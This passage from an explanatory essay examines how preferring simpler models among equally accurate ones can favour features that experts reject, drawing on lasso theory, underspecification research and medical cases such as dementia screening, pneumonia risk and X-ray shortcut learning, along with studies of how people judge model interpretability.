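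Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to bring out the bias, and they only conjecture that it is as harmful elsewhere. Later work suggests that it can be reduced. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in rounds on the same digits and photographs, pushing the later networks to learn more. Networks from late rounds extracted much more information from the photographs than those from early rounds. But on a more realistic image test, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining networks trained from different random starting points.

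Larger models may also take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an experiment in which two models that handle both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were given extra training on images with misleading cues. As the share of these images rose, the models did better on similar images and worse on ordinary ones, which may mean that they had been using shortcuts on the ordinary ones. But the misleading images replaced ordinary ones in the training set, so the models may simply have had less practice with ordinary images.

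### Choosing among correlated inputs

A simple model can also contain a rejected feature by luck. The lasso, a popular method for building small linear models, minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

In the lasso, a larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Suppose two features are almost identical, and either one with a weight of 1 gives the right prediction. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same penalty and nearly the same error, so small chance variations in the data determine which the lasso returns. If we also want as few features as possible, we have to drop one of the two, but the model is equally simple whichever we drop.

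Faletto and Bien proved a version of this for two equally good proxies and a weaker, independent feature. As the data grow, the lasso tends to select one of the proxies, with about an even chance of either, and then the weaker feature. The second proxy adds little once the first is in the model. If there were ten interchangeable inputs and experts accepted only one, the lasso would pick a rejected input about nine times out of ten.

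Rerunning the lasso on many samples of the data and counting how often it selects each feature can make the problem worse, because ten equally good proxies for the same cause each get only about a tenth of the selections. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 cases with ten such proxies and ten weaker features. Many of the weaker features ranked above the proxies, although any one proxy would have predicted better. An analyst who trusted the ranking would wrongly conclude that the most important cause hardly mattered.

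More data may not settle which input belongs in the model. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) write in *A Stable Lasso* that when an irrelevant input is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart, regardless of the amount of data or the penalty. The lasso is not the only method with this problem. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a method that searches for the best possible model with a fixed number of features and also saves the near-optimal ones. In one comparison, feature 599 appeared where feature 600 should have been, with about the same importance.

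Dropping a correlated input can also reverse the apparent effect of the one that remains. Suppose a school tutors nearly everyone in its lower set and hardly anyone in its upper set. Without tutoring, the lower set would average 50 in the exam and the upper set 70. Tutoring adds 5 points, so the lower set averages about 55. A model that uses only the pupil's set predicts about 55 for the lower set and 70 for the upper. A model that uses only tutoring predicts about 55 for tutored pupils and 70 for the rest. The two models tie on accuracy, and each uses one feature.

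In the model that uses tutoring, tutoring appears to lower marks by about 15 points. Teachers would reject a negative effect, and a school that used the model to decide whether to keep tutoring would cancel it. A model with both features could show the true gain of 5 points, but so few pupils break the pattern that the extra feature would barely improve the validation score. Someone who prefers the simplest of the tied models would leave that feature out.

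### Ties that break in new places

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a model-building procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They showed the consequences with genetic scores that predict eye pressure. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers usually cluster them and keep one variant per cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from British data by choosing different variants from the clusters.

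The scores were about equally accurate on other British people, but they differed much more in accuracy on people the study classed as non-British. A score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (correlation 0.135). A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group, but no better in the non-British group. All 1,000 scores used one variant per cluster, so counting features could not have identified the scores that would work in both groups.

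D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the available data has to use the spurious feature. For instance, if the factory's technicians notice cracks that no sensor can detect, the parts count will contain information that the sensors lack. The model without the parts count will have a worse validation score, and the engineers will have to argue for giving up measured accuracy. In an underspecified problem, a sound model scores equally well, but nothing in the procedure favors it. The engineers can therefore insist on the sound model without lowering the validation score.

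Simplicity can't always break a tie between equally accurate epidemic models. A standard model has two parameters: the transmission rate b and the number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of b − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 when b is 0.5 and D is 5, and also when b is 0.4 and D is 10, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%. Neither version is simpler, since both have two parameters, so epidemiologists choose between them using outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus.

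In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the training cases. Networks with similar accuracy often relied on different features, even when they gave the same answer. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about which features mattered, although it often produced fewer near-ties in accuracy than the other changes. The number of tied models is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ.

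Underspecification may shrink as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger language models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This is only partly reassuring, because models can also agree by all learning the same shortcut, as the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments did.

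### When does simplicity favour the rejected feature?

Small changes in the data can determine whether a preference for simplicity helps or hurts. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the answer. They compared two training methods. Stochastic gradient descent, the classic method, learns the strongest feature first and the others later. Muon, a newer and faster method, learns all the features at about the same time.

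When the added pixel was faint, the classic method learned the shapes of the digits first and did better on images without the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, it became the strongest feature, and Muon did better. The comparison used each network at the point in training when it performed best, which a builder could find only by testing on images without the pixel. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also found that standard networks' preference for simple functions is less than ideal for some tasks.

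For a person choosing between finished models with tied scores, the outcome depends on what each model needs in order to reach that score:

- Simplicity favours the rejected feature when that feature is a single, ready-made input, the accepted causes are numerous or poorly measured, and the validation data contain few cases where the shortcut fails.
- It favours the accepted features when a few well-measured causes are enough, and the spurious model has to memorise many patterns or exceptions.
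- It favours neither when the rejected and accepted features are interchangeable, or when the competing models have the same form and size.

Which model is simpler can depend on whether simplicity means fewer features or fewer parameters. Suppose a bank can predict loan defaults equally well from a customer's postcode or from income, debts and years in the same job. The postcode model has one feature and the other has three, so counting features favours the postcode model. But if there are 1,000 postcodes, each with its own default rate, the postcode model has 1,000 parameters, while a linear model with three features has four. Counting parameters favours the linear model, which a credit expert would probably prefer.

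Recoding the inputs can reverse this ranking, as it did for the lender's income and balance columns. If someone replaces each postcode with its past default rate, the postcode model needs only two parameters. It is then simpler by both measures, because neither includes the 1,000 default rates now stored in the data table.

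## What happened when accurate models contradicted experts?

A complete test of the tie-breaking rule would need several tied models, the simplest of which relies on a feature experts reject, and later data to show who was right. None of the cases below meets all these conditions. For each case, we can ask whether the scores were tied, whether the rejected model was simpler, what the experts objected to, and what happened on new data or after somebody corrected the model. All the cases come from medicine, where doctors often have firm views about what raises or lowers a patient's risk.

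### Screening for dementia

Most people with dementia don't see a doctor about their memory until about four years after the first symptoms. To catch it earlier, doctors ask patients a short series of questions, such as what the date is and what name and address they heard a few minutes before. They then add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold.

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used the answers to the individual questions instead of the total score, and added the patient's age, sex and years of education. They had already found that every learning method they tried was more accurate than the threshold, with little difference in accuracy between the methods. They saw this as a reason to use decision trees or rule lists, which doctors can easily follow. This was a use of Domingos's first razor to choose between models of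 similar accuracy.

The rules were easy to follow but made little sense to neurologists. A program called FOCL learned this list from 300 patient records:

1. If the patient has more than five years of education, doesn't know the date and doesn't know the name of a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needs more than two repetitions to learn the address and is over 86, predict normal.
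3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than nine years of education and makes fewer than two mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

The first two rules treat wrong answers and old age as signs of health. A 90-year-old who needs four repetitions is classified as normal, but a 70-year-old who needs four must also recall the address.

FOCL builds each rule one condition at a time. At each step, it adds the condition that best separates healthy patients from impaired ones among the patients who meet the conditions so far. Few patients are left when it adds the last conditions, so a useless question can look informative by chance. When several conditions are about equally informative, FOCL takes the one with the highest score, whether or not it makes medical sense.

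Pazzani and his colleagues then told the program, FOCL, to treat more errors and greater age only as evidence of impairment, and more education only as evidence of health. FOCL ignored any condition that broke these monotonicity constraints. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data into 210 patients for training and 105 for testing.

| Version of FOCL | Tests per list | Tests that contradict experts | Accuracy |
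|---|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 18.63 | 12.13 | 86.0% |
| With pruning | 4.65 | 2.13 | 90.6% |
| With pruning and expert constraints | 4.30 | 0 | 90.7% |

Pruning made the lists much shorter and more accurate, and it removed ten of the twelve contradictions. But it also removed most of the sensible tests, so the share of tests that contradicted experts fell only from 65% to 46%.

The constraints did fix the problem without reducing accuracy. The difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to about a tenth of a patient in each test set. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for instance, counted as evidence of health, accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%. The reversed constraints were just as strict, so the experts' directions contained real information about the patients.

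One of the constrained lists predicts normal for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- more than five years of education and fewer than two mistakes recalling the address
- more than 11 years of education and fewer than two errors saying the months backwards
- more than 17 years of education

Every test now affects the result in the expected direction, but a patient with a doctorate could get every question wrong and still pass. The constraints control the direction of each effect but don't stop the program from leaving out something important.

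To find out whether doctors would use such lists, the researchers showed two neurologists 16 unconstrained and 16 constrained lists in random order. The neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow each one, from 0 to 10. One, who had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained lists 5.56. The other, who had no connection with the project, gave averages of 0.25 and 2.38. Both differences were statistically significant, but the independent neurologist was still unwilling to use most of the constrained lists.

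The ratings correlated more strongly with the number of contradictions in a list (0.43 and 0.62 in absolute value) than with the number of tests (0.21 and 0.02). However, all the lists were short, so there is little evidence about whether the neurologists would mind a long one.

A later study by the same team, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

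In the dementia case, the two kinds of list were equally accurate, but the lists the neurologists rejected were slightly longer, with an average of 4.65 tests against 4.30. Choosing the list with fewer tests would therefore, on average, have slightly favored the kind the neurologists preferred. All the patients came from one database, so the results don't show how either kind of list would have done elsewhere.

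### Survival after prostate cancer

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with a modern method and far more patients in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used the records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer after a diagnosis in 2004 or 2005. The task was to predict from 23 features whether each man would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were.

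The researchers used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model trained on 68,345 patients had an AUC of 0.77, but some of its predictions were odd. It sometimes predicted higher survival at later cancer stages or at higher levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker for the disease). This happened even in ranges where the data included many patients, so a shortage of cases can't fully explain it.

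The team asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if nothing else changed. Where most of them agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature with its main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look. The team then retrained XGBoost with these nine constraints. The AUC was still 0.77, and the odd patterns disappeared.

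Vallon and colleagues also varied the number of training patients from 100 to 8,000, drawing 300 random training sets of each size. They tested every model on the same 17,087 other patients. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models did better, as expected if the clinicians' knowledge made up for missing data. With more patients, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

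The models still disagreed about individual patients. The average difference between their predictions shrank as the training sets grew but levelled off above zero, while the models remained equally accurate. The researchers caution that part of the measured difference in predictions is random variation between training sets. They also report that constraints that contradicted clinical experience reduced performance, which agrees with Pazzani's result for reversed constraints.

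In a further experiment, six clinicians compared the models on 216 patients, 36 each. For each patient, they saw a bar chart from each model showing the five features that mattered most to its prediction and how far each feature raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose which chart showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. Each model was trained on 400 patients, a sample size at which the two performed about equally well but behaved differently.

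The more the two models differed on a patient, the more likely the clinician was to choose the constrained one. Each extra unit on the researchers' scale of difference multiplied the odds of this choice by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). The evidence is modest because only one clinician judged each patient and the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot. The odds could also rise this way even if clinicians chose the unconstrained model for most patients, so the trend doesn't show that they preferred the constrained model overall.

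Here too, the models scored equally well and the experts objected to the direction of an effect, but neither model was simpler in the usual sense, since both were large collections of trees. Sterkenburg's standard judges the simplicity of the class of models, not of its individual members. The constraints rule out many possible models, so by that standard the constrained search was, if anything, simpler. The test patients came from the same database and the same two years as the training patients, so the study can't show which model would do better on later patients.

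### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a model contradicting doctors, which dates from the mid-1990s. A project at several institutions was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another dataset, they were ahead by about 0.02.

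One of the other methods learned rules that people could read, though it was less accurate than the networks. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

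Validation on held-out records can't reveal this problem. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, while 10% of other patients die. The records contain only asthmatics who got intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% for them will score better than one that predicts 20%, on both the training data and the held-out records. If a hospital then uses the 5% model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home, and 20% of them will die.

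The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to use. It could have dealt with asthma by removing that column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt and intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

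This case fits the tie-breaking problem poorly, though it is often told as a warning about accurate models. The scores weren't tied, at least on the first dataset, and the rejected model was the most complex one. The simple model had the same fault, but people could see and repair it, which supports the first razor and not the second. The project didn't go on to use the networks on patients, so the claim that they would have done harm is an inference from medical knowledge, although a convincing one.

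Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset two decades later. It has 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of them died. This time the scores were close to a tie:

| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |

If the death rate in the test set was close to average, about 470 of these patients died, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.011. The best and worst AUCs differ by 0.015. A paired test might still detect differences between some of the models, because they all ranked the same patients.

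An additive model gives each feature its own curve, showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from the risk, and then sums the contributions. The most accurate model also had ten terms for pairs of features, for a total of 56 terms. One term showed asthma lowering the risk, a pattern the earlier logistic regression had also learned. The forest and the boosted trees could learn it from the same records, so a builder probably couldn't have avoided it by picking the simplest or the most accurate of the five models.

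Other curves also showed suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors apparently don't order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing value reflects the doctor's judgment, just as the parts count in the factory example reflected the technicians' judgment. A model that uses this information may fail if the hospital starts testing everyone or uses the model before a doctor has seen the patient.

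Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such edits and demonstrates it on a pneumonia model. The model's predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so the researchers smoothed the curve from 81 to 87. They also edited the asthma term, and called their change conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They can't work out how much to raise it from the hospital's records, which don't show what happens to asthmatics who get ordinary care.

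Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the original model was correct for actuarial purposes and good for health insurers, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they get, and the unedited term helps predict that, but a doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it.

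### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The misleading feature in the pneumonia records was a named column, but in an X-ray it can be a detail at the edge of the picture that nobody thought of as an input.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network could therefore make much better predictions just by recognising which X-rays came from Mount Sinai.

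The researchers measured how much by ranking patients by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test data. We can roughly reproduce this figure from the number of cases at each hospital. About 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the chance that ranking by hospital puts them in the right order is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The chance that both come from the same hospital is about 0.252, and the ranking is then right half the time, which adds 0.126. The total is 0.857.

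A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, it was 0.815. The Indiana figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the drop from 0.931 was statistically significant. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both the NIH and Mount Sinai.

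Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the combined data. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on the combined data but no higher in Indiana. A builder choosing by validation score would have preferred the network that had learned to use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia.

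The hospital ranking is about as simple as a model can be, with one feature and two values. It would be useless in Indiana, where every patient comes from the same hospital network, so its AUC would be exactly 0.5. But it was less accurate than the neural network, so a builder would have rejected it on accuracy alone.

The problem recurred in a more extreme form during the COVID-19 pandemic. Several research groups had reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks from similar data. Other researchers had collected the 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH. A network could therefore tell positive from negative images by any consistent difference between the two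 collections, such as the style of the lettering.

The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks also did badly on outside data.

To see what the networks were using, the researchers highlighted the parts of each image that most affected the prediction. These often included the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.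 Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds sharply. Radiologists don't use lettering or shoulder position to diagnose COVID-19, so they would reject both features.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether simpler models would avoid the shortcuts, since earlier work had suggested that complex models are especially prone to them. They tried a smaller network and a logistic regression that used features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Neither narrowed the gap between old and new hospitals, so simplifying the model did not help in this case.

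Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a model that uses few features carries over to a new source if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the model uses, even if the data differ in every other way. But the theorem doesn't apply if the model relies on a style of lettering that the new hospital doesn't use.

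Later work suggests that the source of the images matters more than the type of model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts, such as the position of the patient. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models, and shortcuts were a major reason. The paper adds that more data doesn't necessarily help.

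*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows how well a shortcut can hide. A chest X-ray can pass through the body from front to back or from back to front, and the heart looks different in each view. The researchers selected real X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had the first view and every healthy patient had the second. The network was right on 97.9% of the validation images. The test images included some where the pairing was the other way round:

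| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, front to back (as in training) | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal heart, back to front (as in training) | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, back to front | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal heart, front to back | 28 | 39.3% |

A network that used only the view would have got every reversed image wrong, so this one had also learned something about hearts. But it did worse than guessing when the view pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The researchers created the perfect pairing of view and diagnosis themselves and don't claim that it occurs in the original data.

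Researchers discovered the faults in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks by testing them on images from other hospitals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that ordinary validation data often share the spurious correlations of the training data. But tests on outside data can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible shortcuts, including the patient's position, also worked at the new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, although the networks kept half of their performance at the new hospitals.

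*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one model uses the disease and another uses a stand-in that agrees with the disease in every population anyone can test. The two models make identical predictions, so their validation records are identical and no further test of the same kind can separate them. An expert who objects to the stand-in has to rely on knowledge of how the disease works.

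### A shorter model and later patients

The X-ray networks were large, so we can't use them to tell whether choosing a small model can itself cause problems on new data. For that, we need to compare a short model with a longer one that scored about the same. The closest recent example is *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, in which Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,356 American patients to predict who would die within a year of a heart transplant.

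The researchers started with five models: a published risk score, logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. They turned each one into a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points for each risk factor. They trained on transplants from 2000 to 2016, chose the number of terms in each nomogram using those from 2017 to 2019, and tested the results on those from 2020 to 2022.

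Each model had a longer and a shorter nomogram. The longer one had 9 to 30 terms and kept at least 99.8% of the best AUC on the 2017–2019 patients. The shorter one had 5 to 11 terms and was the smallest nomogram that kept at least 90% of the original model's advantage over guessing. If the original model had an AUC of 0.64, for example, its advantage was 0.14, so the shorter nomogram needed an AUC of at least 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.626.

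After a new policy for allocating hearts in 2018, transplant recipients were more seriously ill. From the training data to the final test data, the share in intensive care before the transplant rose from 29.5% to 55.1%, and the share with a balloon pump to support the heart rose from 5.7% to 27.9%. On these later patients, all five longer nomograms but none of the five shorter ones met the 90% standard.

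Pigot and colleagues then kept the terms in the shorter nomograms but relearned the shape of each effect from the training data. This fixed two of the five, those from logistic regression and boosted trees. Part of the problem was therefore that the original shapes came from larger models and didn't suit a chart with so few terms. Performance also didn't depend only on the number of terms. The relearned nomogram from the neural network had ten terms, and its AUC was not detectably different from that of a separate additive model with 42. The one from the random forest had eight terms, and its AUC was 0.023 lower than the additive model's.

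The final test was also stricter than the one that selected the shorter nomograms. A nomogram was selected if it reached the 90% mark on the 2017–2019 patients, but to pass the final test, its whole 95% confidence interval had to be above that mark on the later patients. Two of the three relearned nomograms that failed had best estimates above the mark, so they may have failed for lack of data rather than because they were worse.

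The case meets only some of the conditions. The shorter nomograms were clearly simpler, and there were new data to test them on, but the rule that selected them accepted a small loss of accuracy, so they weren't strictly tied with the longer ones. No expert had objected to them either. They ran into difficulty even though clinicians had helped to choose the inputs by reviewing 1,293 variables in the registry.

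The way the researchers selected the models is a likely reason. A search for the smallest model that meets a standard tends to stop at one that barely meets it, sometimes by luck, so it may fall short when the patients change. The one-standard-error rule carries the same risk because it also picks the smallest model within a margin.

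## How well do experts judge a model by its features?

The doctors in the dementia and prostate studies said whether each input should raise or lower a prediction, and the builders could follow their advice without losing accuracy. But the doctors judged one input at a time. Judging a finished model is harder, because the expert has to understand the model and notice any feature that will fail in use, without rejecting one that is merely unfamiliar.

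### Does a smaller model help?

People who follow Domingos's first razor often treat a model's size as a measure of how easy it is to understand. In *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Alex Freitas (2014) objected that the number of rules or leaves doesn't measure what they mean to the reader, and that an expert may distrust a model that looks too simple for a complicated subject.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. For example, the paper describes a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls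 on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but conflicts with what we know about weather. A small model that relies on a rejected feature has the same defect, which making the model smaller won't fix.

Small models do well in tests of comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that a 2011 study by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) collected answers from 69 people to 98 questions about decision trees. It proposes measures of difficulty based on how deep the leaves lie and how the tree branches, so two trees with the same number of leaves can differ in difficulty.

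Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity matter. They wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice round and stayed attentive. Each extra rule added about a second to people's response time. People also found longer sets harder to use, but the number of rules had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed.

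New concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. When a rule set combined several symptoms into one concept and used that concept in its rules, people took about six seconds longer per concept. They were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the concept out than when they used a name for it, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Shortening a model by defining new terms may therefore make it harder to read.

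The hardest question for people was whether the model's answer would change if one input changed. In the experiment on model size, this took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out the model's answer, and they made more mistakes. An expert has to answer the same question to check, for example, whether a model treats men and women differently.

### When people prefer the longer model

People don't always prefer the model that is quicker to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour agreements, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones easier when it was contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help people who can connect them to something they already know. In a 1993 study by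 Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a method that listed how strongly every attribute counted for or against a diagnosis.

In their own test, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 258 online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. For example, the short rule might classify a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and the long one if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The workers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

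The researchers measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no link. Tau was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, so people tended to find longer rules more plausible on those topics. For traffic accidents and films, tau was close to zero.

Some of this preference came from misreading the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means anyone who is either, but a rule that joins two conditions with "and" applies only to cases that meet both. When the researchers admitted only workers who passed test questions on this point, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

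In another experiment, the workers saw how many cases each rule covered and how often it was right. Across all the pairs of rules, they favoured those with higher percentages and paid no detectable attention to the number of cases. In one pair, a short rule about films was right in 518 of 995 cases (52%), while a longer one was right in 29 of 55 (53%). The second figure has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases, so judging by percentage alone favours rules that fit a handful of cases by luck.

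The participants were lay workers, and nobody asked them which model would predict better. The studies still show that an expert may dislike a short model because it leaves out familiar details, even if every feature in it is sound.

### Finding a mistake in a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a task closer to an expert's. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. One version used two features, bathrooms and floor area, the other used eight, and the two were almost equally accurate. Some participants saw how much the model added for each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Except in one unusual case, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price.

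People who could see the two-feature model's workings were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

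The extra numbers probably distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

Rudin had a better experience with experts. Her data on manhole fires in New York's power grid included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her first black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to simple models and showed them to the power engineers, whose comments helped her team find faults in the data and refine the problem. She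 says the models then became much more accurate than the black boxes had ever been.

Her account gives no accuracy figures, and it compares a simple model on corrected data with a complex one on faulty data. The complex model might also have improved if she had retrained it on the corrected data. The case is therefore stronger evidence that readable models help engineers find faults than that they predict more accurately once the faults are fixed. Unlike the people pricing apartments, the engineers knew how the records were produced and could get the data and the model changed, while the participants could only adjust one price at a time.

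### Can people pick the model that will work elsewhere?

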